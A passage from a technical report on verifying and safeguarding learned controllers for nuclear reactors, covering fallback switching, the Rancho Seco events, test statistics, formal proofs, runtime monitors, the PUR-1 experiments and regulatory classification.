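Suppose the plant is in *R* now. The monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's action would produce at the next step. If that state is also in *R*, the learned controller keeps control, because the verified controller could still take over a step later. If not, the verified controller takes over immediately, and the limits will hold from then on, by definition, because the present state is in *R*. Either way the plant stays in *R*, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

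The monitor therefore switches to the backup at the edge of *R*, which the plant usually reaches before the operating limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also requires the backup to start before the plant leaves its safe operating region.

Engineers can calculate *R* in advance, or the monitor can simulate the verified controller from each predicted state until the plant reaches a terminal set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model error. This is a drawback for a reactor, where xenon takes days to settle.

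In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prefer Simplex to barrier-based filters and blending. Barrier-based filters can switch a correction on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out actuators. Blending gradually shifts control from one controller to the other, but their commands can cancel out. If one commands a 10-step withdrawal of the rods and the other a 10-step insertion, an even blend leaves the rods where they are. On a mobile robot steered by a behaviour-cloned policy, Jäger and colleagues' monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, because they had done most of the calculation in advance. That was feasible for a robot whose tracking error has two components, but it would be much harder for a reactor core.

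In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues propose a version of Simplex in which checks during operation replace advance verification of the fallback. The fallback can then be a controller that is hard to verify beforehand, such as model predictive control. On a reactor, these checks would add to the time needed for a handover.

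### Is there enough time to hand over?

Suppose the axial offset may not exceed 5%, and a fault in the learned controller makes it rise by 0.1 percentage points a minute. The fallback corrects the offset by changing the boron concentration. Assume that the monitor needs three one-minute readings to tell the fault from noise, that the fallback takes a minute to compute its first action, and that the boron takes 10 minutes to reach the core. The rise then slows steadily to zero over another 10 minutes.

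| Stage | Time | Rise in offset |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 min | 0.3 points |
| Computing | 1 min | 0.1 points |
| Actuator delay | 10 min | 1.0 points |
| Drift slows to zero | 10 min | 0.5 points |
| Total | 24 min | 1.9 points |

The offset therefore stays within the limit only if it is at or below 3.1% when the fault begins. If the fault begins at 3.5%, the offset peaks at 5.4%, above the limit. The first three delays total 14 minutes and the offset takes 15 to reach the limit, but it is still rising when the boron arrives.

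How high the offset can safely be when a fault begins depends heavily on the choice of fallback. An optimiser that needs 20 minutes to compute a plan adds another 1.9 points of drift, so the offset could be no higher than 1.2% when the fault began. Control rods act within seconds. If they could stop the drift at once, the offset could start as high as 4.6%, but inserting them would lower the coolant temperature, which the fallback also has to control.

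### Handing over during a xenon transient

Holding a setpoint keeps power and temperature steady, but xenon continues to change. Suppose the learned controller has been managing the boron, the fallback is a PID loop that holds temperature with the control rods, and nobody changes the boron after the handover. If xenon at full power lowers reactivity by 2%, and the rods can absorb another 0.3% before they reach their insertion limit, they can offset a fall in xenon of up to 15% of its full-power level.

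If the learned controller fails five hours after a cut to 50% power, near the xenon peak, xenon falls slowly and the rods reach their limit after a little more than eight hours, which gives the crew plenty of time to take over boron control. But if the reactor has spent eight hours at 50% and the controller fails just after returning it to full power, xenon falls quickly and the rods reach their limit in about 55 minutes. The rods also push power into the lower half of the core, so the axial offset may leave its band sooner.

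The same fallback is therefore adequate only at some hours of the day. The monitor would have to simulate the fallback through several hours of changing xenon before each step of a manoeuvre. With this fallback, the monitor would probably forbid many power increases that an operator or an optimiser could manage safely. To avoid that, engineers could store a boron schedule for the fallback to follow and update the schedule whenever the monitor accepts a new plan. But the schedule would come from the same model as the plan, so it would contain the same errors.

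### Bumpless transfer and repeated switching

Switching from the learned controller to a conventional PID loop can itself disturb the plant. While the learned controller is active, the idle PID loop keeps integrating an error that its own output cannot reduce, so its integral term may become very large. If the rods are at step 180 and the idle loop's output corresponds to step 150, switching to that loop immediately produces a command to insert them 30 steps.

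Bumpless transfer prevents this jump. While the loop is idle, software keeps resetting its integral term *S* to

*S* = (*u*<sub>L</sub> − *A*·*e* − *C*·d*e*/d*t*)/*B*

where *u*<sub>L</sub> is the learned controller's command and the other symbols are those of the PID formula. The loop's output then equals *u*<sub>L</sub> at the moment of the switch, and the rods move gradually from step 180. If *u*<sub>L</sub> is itself the fault, however, a smooth start is undesirable, because the fallback begins by continuing the wrong action. The monitor can instead start it from the last command that it accepted.

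If the learned controller regains control as soon as the plant is back in *R*, it may repeat its mistake and have to hand over again, and this switching may move the rods back and forth for hours. Engineers can prevent this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds, for example by handing over at an offset of 3.1% and returning control only below 2%. They can also set a minimum time between switches. Jäger and colleagues note that a suitable minimum keeps a system stable as it switches between controllers.

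*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's version retrains the neural controller during operation and lets it resume control. For a reactor, it seems safer to let the crew decide when the neural controller resumes, since a fault caused by a particular xenon pattern could recur at the next load change. Operators may also turn off a fallback that takes over too often. One pilot in the studies behind the F-16's automatic recovery system said that a single needless manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

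### Rancho Seco, 1985

On 26 December 1985, the Rancho Seco plant near Sacramento was running at 76% power when its integrated control system lost its 24-volt supply. This conventional system coordinated the reactor, feedwater and steam valves. Plants from other suppliers used several electrically separate systems, so if one failed, the others tended to keep the plant stable. The NRC's investigation report, *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* (1986), attributes the loss to a single module that monitored the supply voltage. A bad wire connection had probably made the module switch off all the power supplies.

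With no control signal, the steam and feedwater valves moved to half open. The designers had expected this to disturb the plant less than moving them to fully open or fully closed. The main feedwater pumps slowed to their minimum speed, the primary circuit heated up, and the protection system shut the reactor down on high pressure.

The half-open steam valves and the auxiliary feedwater pumps then removed far more heat than the shut-down core was producing. The coolant temperature fell by 180°F (100°C) in 26 minutes. Cooling this fast can crack a reactor vessel if the pressure inside is high.

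The crew could no longer operate the affected valves from the control room and had to send people to close them by hand. One person used too much force with a wrench and damaged a feedwater valve, which reopened. The isolation valve on the same line had seized because nobody had maintained it since the plant began operating. The cooling stopped only when operators found two switches off in a control cabinet and turned them back on. When power returned, the control signals for several valves were at 100%, a real case of a transfer with a bump, and the operators had to lower them quickly.

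The investigators concluded that the event had not seriously threatened the vessel. A serious threat would have required the temperature to drop rapidly by another 215°F (about 120°C) while the pressure stayed high. There was no significant release of radioactivity. A month later, the NRC described the event to all US plants in *IE Information Notice No. 86-04* (1986), but did not require them to do anything.

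### What defeats a fallback

The operators at Rancho Seco were the fallback for the control system, but they had received no classroom or simulator training on a total loss of power to it or on the return of power. The emergency procedures did not cover this situation either. The plant had recently modified a panel outside the control room so that operators could use it to close the steam valves without the control system, but nobody remembered this during the event.

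A learned controller could make this problem worse. If it handles every load change for two years, the crew will have little recent experience of doing so by hand, and it will probably hand over in the most difficult conditions. The plant could preserve the crew's skills by scheduling some load changes under manual control and others under the PID fallback. This would also test the fallback's equipment, though performance would be slightly worse on those days.

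A fallback controller in good working order can still fail if it shares sensors with the controller it replaces. In March 1978, someone at the Rancho Seco plant dropped a light bulb, which cut power to many instruments. *Transfer of Lead Responsibility*, an internal NRC memo, says the plant lost about two-thirds of its temperature, pressure, flow and level signals. The control system was still working, but it acted on false signals and closed the feedwater valves. Another controller with the same inputs might well have done the same. The protection system shut the reactor down properly, but the operators then had too few working instruments to control the cooling. A later NRC review found that a slightly different course of events could have damaged the core without any further equipment failure.

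In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose a learned controller and its fallback each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If 1% of the learned controller's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail about once in 90,000 days, or 11 times as often.

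A shared plant model is another common cause of failure. If the monitor uses the simulator in which the learned controller was trained, it will approve actions that exploit the simulator's errors. *GURU* cites operating experience showing that the main common-cause concern for digital control is software faults shared by identical copies, and gives design diversity as the established defence. Running a second copy of the network on another computer would therefore protect against a computer failure but not a bad policy. A PID loop is a more diverse backup because it runs without a plant model, but engineers may have tuned it on the same simulator, and it may read the same thermometers.

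Monitors can detect some of these faults by checking that each component is still sending signals and that the measurements are plausible. During the 1985 event, the main feedwater recorder showed a flow near the middle of its scale when the real flow was zero, so a range check alone would have accepted the reading.

### The NRC's review of control-system failures

The NRC was already studying such failures before the 1985 event. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had complained in a letter that most safety analyses paid little attention to the reliability of control systems. The analyses partly assumed that a failed control system is only unavailable, but it may also drive the reactor into an unsafe state. In 1981 the subject became Unresolved Safety Issue A-47. According to the NRC's *Item A-47*, the staff looked for failures, alone or in selected combinations, that could cause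 excessive pressure, cooling, heating or water levels, or an unwanted change in reactivity.

The Rancho Seco investigators criticised the study while it was still under way because it appeared to include only events that could exceed the design basis of the plant it examined. It therefore left out frequent, less severe failures that force the protection system to act, and its results did not apply well to plants with a different control system.

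In the *Request for Action Related to Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-47* (1989), the NRC staff concluded that operators can mitigate the effects of control-system failures if the failures leave enough protection channels working to shut down the reactor and start the safety systems. The staff also asked all pressurised water reactors to have automatic protection against overfilling the steam generators. Overfilling can put water into the steam lines and, in severe cases, break them, but such events "normally have not been analyzed", and many plant designs did not address them. This protection was not to share a power source or cabinet with the feedwater control, and a single fire should not be likely to disable both. Plants also had to test the overfill protection periodically.

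### The argument from the protection system

Some engineers may feel that a learned controller needs little verification because a separate system will shut the reactor down if anything goes wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. The protection system acts whatever the controller does.
2. Every controller error leads to an event that the safety analyses already cover.
3. The resulting shutdowns are tolerable.
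4. The controller and the protection system share nothing whose failure could affect both.

If all four are true, a bad controller can cost its owner money but cannot damage the core.

There is a good case for this. Conventional control systems already have this status in the US, where plants do not rely on them for any safety function during an accident. The equipment also limits what any controller can do, because the rod drives have a top speed and the water pumps have a maximum flow. An analysis of the fastest possible rod withdrawal therefore covers a neural network as well as a PID loop. The A-47 review found that most plants already had substantial protection against control-system failures, and even at Rancho Seco the reactor shut down automatically.

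Shutting down the reactor does not undo everything a controller has done. At Rancho Seco the protection system acted correctly, but nearly all of the dangerous cooling came afterwards. The safety system itself opened additional feedwater valves, which increased the cooling until operators closed them. The protection system also does not measure every quantity that has an operating limit, so a controller could raise power faster than the fuel's condition allows and crack the cladding without reaching any protection setpoint.

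The second premise was false at Rancho Seco. The plant's safety report did not analyse a loss of power to the control system. The closest case was a broken steam line, but that analysis covered only 100 seconds and assumed the control system would help end the cooling. A learned controller that coordinates several actuators could cause similar difficulties, because it can adjust rods, boron and feedwater in a harmful combination even if each adjustment is harmless alone. Engineers could make this premise largely hold by giving each actuator a fixed limit outside the learned software and analysing the worst combinations those limits allow.

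How tolerable shutdowns are depends on how often they happen. Each one places a demand on the protection system. If the system fails to act once in 100,000 demands, a controller that causes one extra shutdown a year adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an unprotected event, and one that causes ten adds 1 in 10,000. Shutdowns also count toward the limited number of large temperature changes the plant is designed to withstand. If a utility installed the same control policy in 20 reactors, an unusual grid request could shut down several at once, just when the grid needed them.

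The fourth premise is an engineering requirement that plants have not always fully met. The NRC's 1989 letter accepted some designs in which one of three water-level channels served both feedwater control and overfill protection, with any two channels able to trigger the protection. If the shared channel wrongly reads low, the control system adds too much water, and the same channel fails to signal the overfill. The protection then triggers only if both remaining channels work, so the fault that causes the overfill also uses up the design's tolerance for one failed channel.

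## Verification by simulation, proof and test on real reactors

Neither a fallback nor the protection system can make up for every mistake, so engineers need evidence about the learned controller itself. They can verify the neural network alone, the closed loop of network and plant, the safety filter, or the plant model that the other evidence depends on.

| What engineers verify | Usual method | What remains unproved |
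|---|---|---|
| Network | Calculate bounds on its outputs for a range of inputs | That those outputs keep the plant within its limits |
| Closed loop | Simulate many runs, or calculate every state the plant could reach | That the runs or starting states cover real operation, and that the plant model is right |
| Filter | Prove that every accepted action leaves a way to stay within the limits | That the filter's model and its estimate of the plant's state are accurate enough |
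| Plant model | Compare its predictions with measurements | That it is accurate in conditions the plant has not yet been through |

Engineers also have to check that the code installed in the plant computes the same thing as the version they analysed.

### How many clean runs are enough

Most of the evidence for learned reactor controllers comes from simulated runs of the closed loop. Suppose a controller breaks a limit in an unknown share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

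(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 500 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A controller that failed in 0.6% of runs would still pass all 500 about one time in 20.

To show that a controller breaches operating limits in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, engineers need about 30,000 simulated runs without a breach. At 48 hours each, these runs cover about 164 years of operation. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 50 reactors that followed load all year would have about one breach a year.

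The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the test contains one breach and 6.3/*n* if it contains two. If every day resembled the test set, the 99.8% feasibility rate of Beja-Battais and colleagues' checked policies would mean about one breach of the operating limit every three years. But if a single network had one breach in 500 runs, its true rate could be as high as 0.95%, or a breach every seven months.

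Beja-Battais and colleagues averaged results over 20 trained networks, giving 10,000 runs for each design. If all 20 networks were tested on the same 500 schedules, the runs left out any rare kind of schedule missing from those 500. A plant would also install only one network, which might perform worse than the average.

Each time engineers retrain the policy, they need to restart the test count and use new schedules. If they find a breach, retrain, and repeat the test on the same schedules, a clean result proves little because they have fitted the policy to those schedules.

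Beja-Battais and colleagues report 46 seconds per run on a fast simulator with their check included. At that speed, 30,000 runs take about 16 days on one workstation. Argonne's full physics model would take 115 days for a single 48-hour run and more than 9,000 years for 30,000. Testing on this scale is therefore practical only with simplified models.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't correct for a test set that leaves out part of real operation. Suppose a policy acting alone passes 30,000 runs on ordinary schedules, but one real 48-hour period in 100 contains a sudden reversal like those in Beja-Battais and colleagues' harder test. If the policy broke the limit in about 75% of those periods, as their better policies did in that test, its real breach rate would be about 0.75%, which is 75 times the 0.01% bound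 from the 30,000 runs.

Engineers can test each kind of schedule separately and weight the results by how often each kind occurs. This requires knowing how often grid operators will reverse their requests. Engineers can also use an optimiser to search for schedules that make the controller fail. This finds weaknesses much faster than random testing, but it doesn't show how often the controller would breach its limits in operation, because the search picks bad schedules far more often than they would occur there.

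An error in a model affects every simulation run in the same way. The Argonne policy rarely broke a limit in its reduced model but began to oscillate near a limit in the full one. More runs in the reduced model would not have revealed this problem, which could be found only by comparison with a better model or a real reactor.

Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, compared a detailed neutron simulation with measurements from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A digital twin is a set of models that runs alongside a plant and keeps updating from its measurements. They placed more than 60 gold foils in the reactor and calculated the neutron flux from the radioactivity of the gold. The simulation differed from the foil measurements by 6.75% on average, and by 2.89% where the flux was medium or high.

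The detailed simulation takes hours, so the twin uses a neural surrogate for the flux. The surrogate differed from the simulation by 3.62% on average, but from the foil measurements by 17.81%. Judging it by its agreement with the simulation would therefore have understated its error at the foils by a factor of about five.

Errors in the separate models also combine. When Theos and colleagues ran the whole twin through two cycles from shutdown to 65% power and back, its predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average, which met their target of more than 90% accuracy. They attribute the difference mainly to errors in the calibrated effect of the control rods and to errors passed from one model to the next. A power reactor's filter would need a much better model. The core in the earlier example had an *F*<sub>Q</sub> of 2.16 against a limit of 2.32, a margin of about 7%,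 so a 9% error in local heat rate would exceed the margin.

### Bounds and proofs

Formal methods cover every case in a stated set instead of a sample. The simplest calculate bounds on a network's output. Take a toy policy with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that each lie between 0 and 1:

*u* = max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

Each "max" is one neuron. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *u* must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the first neuron can't be at its lowest while the second is at its highest. The calculation therefore can't prove that *u* is never negative, even though that is true.

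A verification tool can then split the problem into two cases. If *a* is at most *b*, the second neuron is zero and *u* = *a* + *b*. Otherwise, *u* = 2*b*. In both cases *u* lies between 0 and 2, which proves the claim. Each neuron split this way can double the number of cases, so 100 neurons could in principle require about 10<sup>30</sup> cases. Tools avoid most of these by dropping any case that a rough bound settles.

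Engineers might prove that a boron policy never injects borated water while the axial offset is more than 4 points above its reference, since that would push the offset higher. This proof is a useful check against gross errors, but it doesn't show that the offset will stay below 5 points. That depends on the xenon, the pumps and the delay before the boron acts, none of which are in the network.

Reachability analysis brings in the plant. It is the method of tools such as *POLAR-Express* (2023), and it works roughly as follows:

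1. Engineers choose a set of starting states, such as every axial offset from −1% to 1% combined with a range of xenon amounts.
2. The tool bounds the actions the network could take anywhere in that set.
3. It uses the plant model to calculate a new set that contains every state the plant could reach at the next step.
4. It repeats this to the end of the horizon. If no set touches the limit, then no starting state leads to a breach within that time, according to the model.

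The calculated sets are always somewhat too large, and the excess grows with each step. If each 10-minute step overstated the width by 2%, a set 0.1 points wide would seem only slightly wider after three steps. After 288 steps, or 48 hours, it would seem 30 points wide, which is too wide to prove anything about a 5-point limit.

In the mid-2020s, typical test problems for these closed-loop tools ranged from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with twelve. Most covered less than a minute of simulated time and used networks of up to several hundred neurons. Beja-Battais and colleagues' reactor model has 22 variables and combines very fast changes with very slow ones. Proving their policy safe over the next half hour may be possible, but a proof over two days of load following looks unrealistic with these methods. Lee and colleagues' language model, with 360 million weights, is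 far larger than the networks such tools handle in a control loop.

Reactor controllers also have to act on estimates of the xenon concentration. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that work from uncertain state information. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis solves an equation over the whole range of states to find those from which a system can breach its limits. The standard method solves the equation on a grid of states, and the computation grows so fast with each added variable that the practical limit is about five or six variables. Engineers would have to simplify their model of the core drastically before using it.

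Engineers can use a logical proof to verify a controller over unlimited operating time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a logic designed for systems that combine continuous physics with discrete decisions. Engineers can first prove that any controller whose actions stay within certain bounds keeps the plant within its limits, and then prove that the network's actions stay within those bounds. The first part involves only the physics, not the network, but for a core with moving xenon it is as hard as finding a terminal set.

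No one seems to have published a proof of this kind for a learned controller on a reactor model that includes xenon. Components with linear models are better candidates, because reachability methods for linear systems handle many more variables. Argonne's reference governor, with its linear model of 13 variables, is one example.

In a 2023 talk at Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Symposium 11.0*, Jake Farber said that machine-learning control "lacks history of verifiable stability and performance". He would leave direct control of the plant to conventional methods that have these properties and use learning in the supervisory layer, where he considers it less risky.

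### Monitoring during operation

Tests and proofs apply only to the conditions that engineers considered beforehand. Theos and colleagues concluded from their work at PUR-1 that validation before operation is insufficient, because models become unreliable once the reactor moves outside the conditions in their training data. Engineers therefore need a monitor that detects this distribution shift and faulty sensors while the controller runs.

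The PUR-1 twin compares each measurement with the prediction of a Kalman filter. It squares the difference, divides it by the variance expected from noise and model error, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3.84, 5% of normal readings cause an alarm, or 180 false alarms an hour at one reading a second. Theos and colleagues therefore allow for a margin above this threshold and also count alarms over time to distinguish a brief burst after a setpoint change from a lasting fault.

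If the noise follows a normal distribution, a monitor that uses single readings would need a threshold of about 26 to give only one false alarm a month. A reading would then have to be five standard deviations from the prediction to cause an alarm, instead of two, so the monitor would miss many moderate faults. Slow faults are even harder to detect. If a thermometer drifts gradually, the Kalman filter may adjust its estimate to follow it, which keeps the difference between the reading and the prediction small.

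A change in either the sensor or the plant can trigger an alarm, and a second sensor of a different type can help to determine which has changed. The monitor also has to handle missing measurements. During a communication failure, the PUR-1 estimator continues from its model, and a PID loop can use the estimate in place of the missing reading. The longer the failure lasts, the more the loop depends on a model that is not being corrected by measurements.

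Engineers can detect unfamiliar conditions with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress normal data and reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar data poorly, so a large error is a warning. It can detect an unusual combination of readings even when each is within its normal range, but it can detect a shift only in the quantities it receives. Late in the fuel cycle, a reactor might show familiar readings while an injection of pure water has much less effect than it had in training. A monitor would detect this only by comparing the plant's response to each injection with the predicted response.

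Purdue researchers use autoencoders for PUR-1's radiation sensors. In slides on the project, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, warns that having too little data from abnormal states can limit how well learned detectors perform. Power reactors have the same problem because they spend very little time in the conditions that are most important to detect.

### MIT's graphite pile

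The first of the experiments on real nuclear hardware used an assembly that cannot sustain a chain reaction, which avoided most of the danger. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built this assembly, a graphite pile, in 1957. It is a cube of graphite blocks and natural uranium, about 2.3 metres on each side, with a *k* of about 0.8. A separate source supplies neutrons, each of which leads to an average of only five in total, including itself. The pile produces far less than a watt of heat. The US Department of Energy's programme for university research listed "a lenient regulatory approval process" among the reasons to use it (NEUP, 2019).

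In *Demonstrating Autonomous Control Framework Using Graphite Exponential Pile*, Phillips, Yu and colleagues (2022) installed two motor-driven absorbing rods and a moving neutron detector. One rod served as an unknown disturbance. A neural network located that rod from the detector's readings, and the system moved the second rod to the mirror-image position to make the neutron flux symmetric again.

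The network located the first rod to within about 4 cm, and the flux on the two sides then matched to just over 1%. In a later talk at the same symposium as Farber's, the team reported an accuracy of 1.5 cm with the detector counting for 120 seconds. A simulated version of the system did better than the real one. Phillips and colleagues attributed the difference to uncertainties in the real pile's geometry, materials, and rod and detector positions.

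They also fed faulty detector signals to the system. The best of three detection methods rejected 95% of them, and the other two had accuracies of 75% and 68.5%.

The pile's physics provided the protection in this experiment, because no rod movement could have started a growing chain reaction. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor test of reactor control. A controller on a critical reactor cannot wait two minutes for a measurement, because with a *k* of 1.001, power would grow more than sevenfold in that time. The team suggested, as a logical next step, letting a network move the regulating rod of a research reactor.

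### Remote control of PUR-1

PUR-1 can sustain a chain reaction and was the first US reactor licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls, which makes it convenient for such experiments. The Tomorrow's World Today article *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* compares its output to the power needed for about 10 microwave ovens, which suggests about 10 kW. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat, roughly 300,000 times as much.

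Purdue's project has become more cautious. Chatzidakis (2023) gave its goal as "autonomous control", to be demonstrated by operating PUR-1 remotely, but the slides in Chatzidakis (2025) gave it as semi-autonomous control. In the 2026 design, a learned classifier identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power. Fixed rules then restrict the possible control actions, and a transformer forecasts the result of each remaining one. A separate scoring system rules out any action that would violate a safety constraint and picks the action with the best forecast.

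This works like a predictive safety filter that uses a neural network as its model, so a bad forecast could lead it to accept a bad action. The project has tested load following and false sensor signals. According to Tomorrow's World Today, an AI program tested on the digital twin predicted power changes with 99% accuracy. That figure measures only prediction, and a controller could still respond badly to an accurate forecast.

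The twin receives data from the reactor's control system through a one-way link and sends commands only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig moves an auxiliary rod, a sealed plastic container of indium foils that changes the reactivity slightly. The operators still control the reactor's three ordinary rods, and the reactor's own safety system can shut the reactor down whatever the auxiliary rod does.

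In July 2026, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue used this kind of arrangement to adjust PUR-1's power from Idaho. Computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana worked together in real time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that the team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model. The system moved the auxiliary rod to hold the power steady against small fluctuations, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand.

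The announcement gives no power level, tracking error or test duration, and does not compare the learned model with the ordinary loop. Accounts of what the learned model did also differ. Idaho National Laboratory writes that it ran in software that simulates the reactor, whereas Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the model itself simulated the reactor's physics. Neither makes clear whether the model chose the rod movements. The paper by Theos and colleagues, published the following month, lists reinforcement learning among the twin's control methods but reports no result for it. The paper does show a PID loop and a predictive controller during bursts of lost data.

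The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a remote computer can adjust a real reactor's power through a small, separate rod, but weak evidence about how well a learned policy controls a reactor.

The hardware work exposed problems that a simulation could easily have missed. The signal for the auxiliary rod's position was noisy, and its ultrasonic sensor sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects, so Theos and colleagues had to smooth the signal and move the sensor. They also measured an average delay of 390 milliseconds for encrypted data. This left 610 milliseconds of the one-second cycle for calculation and display, and the three-dimensional flux display sometimes took longer than that.

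### What a low-power reactor cannot test

PUR-1's delayed neutrons behave much like those of a power reactor, so it is a fair test of how a controller handles fast changes in power, but it barely tests how one handles xenon. If each kilogram of its uranium-235 undergoes fission at one three-hundredth of the rate in a power reactor, which is plausible for a reactor of this size, the coefficient for neutron capture in the xenon equation falls from 0.30 to 0.001, and nearly all the xenon disappears by decay. After a cut to half power, xenon would fall from the start, whereas in the power reactor it rose by 28%. Even after days at full power, xenon would take away only about 0.03% in reactivity, compared with 2% in the power reactor. PUR-1's core of 16 fuel elements is also too small for xenon to make power swing between the top and bottom.

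PUR-1 also operates equally far from the thermal limits. In a five-hour experiment, the water near the surface of its pool warmed by about 0.2°C an hour. Natural convection circulates the water without pumps, and the reactor has no steam generator or turbine. No manoeuvre at PUR-1 could bring the fuel near the boiling crisis, close the gap between hot pellets and their cladding, or make a controller choose between moving rods and changing boron.

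A power plant could test some of this without giving up control by running a shadow test, in which the learned controller receives live measurements and calculates actions that nobody carries out. Engineers can then check its estimate of xenon, its response to real sensor noise, and how often a filter would have rejected its actions. One reactor provides about 180 separate 48-hour periods a year, so a year without a rejected action would show only that rejections occur in fewer than about 1.6% of periods. The crew would also control the plant throughout, so it would never enter the states that the learned controller's own mistakes would have caused.

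## What regulators and operators would have to accept

How much evidence a controller needs depends on how much the plant's safety relies on it. Designers and regulators decide this by assigning a safety class to each piece of control equipment. Separate rules govern who may change a reactor's power, and regulators wrote most of them for human operators.

### How the safety class sets the evidence

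The IAEA's guide on safety classification (2014) starts with functions, such as shutting the reactor down or holding the coolant temperature. Designers rank each function by the consequences if it fails, how often the plant will need it, and how much it helps bring the plant to a safe state.

The international standard IEC 61226 sorts the functions of instruments and controls into three categories. Category A functions, such as automatic shutdown, play the main part in keeping the consequences of an accident acceptable. Category B functions support them, and category C functions contribute indirectly. A companion standard, IEC 61513, requires class 1 equipment for category A functions, class 2 or better for category B, and class 3 or better for category C.

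Class 1 software must be simple and predictable, and people independent of its developers must check each step of development. The demands on classes 2 and 3 are lighter. In every class, engineers normally write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that meets it. They can do this for the code that runs a neural network but not for its weights, which come out of training.

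In British practice, each step up in class also calls for roughly ten times the reliability. Suppose a class 3 controller may break an operating limit through its own fault no more than once in ten years of load following. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need about 5,500 simulated 48-hour runs without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence. They need 55,000 runs to show a rate of once in 100 years, and 550,000 for once in 1,000 years. At 46 seconds a run, the speed of Beja-Battais and colleagues' simulator, the three tests would take three days, a month and almost ten months.

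US rules mainly distinguish safety-related equipment, which the plant relies on during an accident, from everything else. The newer rules in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations add a class in between for equipment that is not safety-related but still significant for safety.

Under criterion 24 of the NRC's general design criteria, the protection system must still meet all its reliability, redundancy and independence requirements after any component it shares with the control system fails. Under criterion 25, it must protect the fuel against any single malfunction of the reactivity control systems, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. A single fault could make a program that commands both rods and boron adjust both wrongly, so engineers would have to analyse the combination as a single malfunction. The introduction to the criteria also lists systematic failures that disable redundant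 parts of these systems at the same time, and identical copies of one network could fail in this way.

### Where a learned supervisor would fall

A learned controller that only chooses setpoints, with PID loops below it and a separate protection system, would probably belong in category C or no category. In the US it would not be safety-related. Several design decisions could raise its classification.

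The most obvious reason to give the controller a higher safety class is that the safety analysis relies on it, for example by assuming that it will reduce power after a pump fails. Its class also rises if nothing else can keep a variable within its limit. For axial offset, the crew has alarms and can adjust the rods and boron by hand, so the controller is not the only defence. But the crew no longer counts as a defence if the controller runs the core too close to the limit for them to take over in time. The class also rises if a fault in the controller could start an event more often, or in a worse form, than the safety analysis assumes.

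If the plant's owner claims that a safety filter makes a bad policy harmless, the safety claim depends on the filter, so the filter needs the higher safety class while the policy can stay in the lower one. This is the main regulatory attraction of filters. However, the higher class also applies to the filter's plant model, its xenon estimate and whatever replaces a rejected action. Argonne's reference governor, with its small linear model, might meet these demands. Meeting them would be much harder for the filter of Beja-Battais and colleagues, which depends on a nonlinear optimiser that may stop before it finds an admissible plan.

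At an existing US plant, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations determines whether the owner needs the agency's approval before installing a learned controller. The owner needs approval if, among other things, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, or could cause a malfunction with a result not analysed in the plant's safety report. A learned controller that coordinates several actuators could easily need approval under the second criterion.

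### Who may change a reactor's power

For existing US plants, section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly affect reactivity or power. Anyone who adjusts other equipment that may affect power, such as the turbine's load setting, needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

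These rules do not forbid automation. PID loops have moved control rods for decades, with an operator present who can switch them off. A learned controller that carries out a schedule the crew has approved seems to fit the same pattern. A controller that follows commands from the grid operator's computers is harder to fit, since the rule requires the reactor operator's knowledge and consent. It is unclear from the text whether a reactor operator could consent in the morning to all of that day's grid commands.

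In France, RTE's computers already adjust the output of reactors that provide frequency regulation, within a band that the crew has set aside, and the crew does not approve each movement. In the UK, Condition 12 of the standard nuclear site licence requires suitably qualified people for any duty that may affect safety, and "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate. A British operator would therefore have to show that its authorised person can really supervise a learned controller, which is difficult if the controller acts faster than the person can judge its actions.

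### What the newer US rules change

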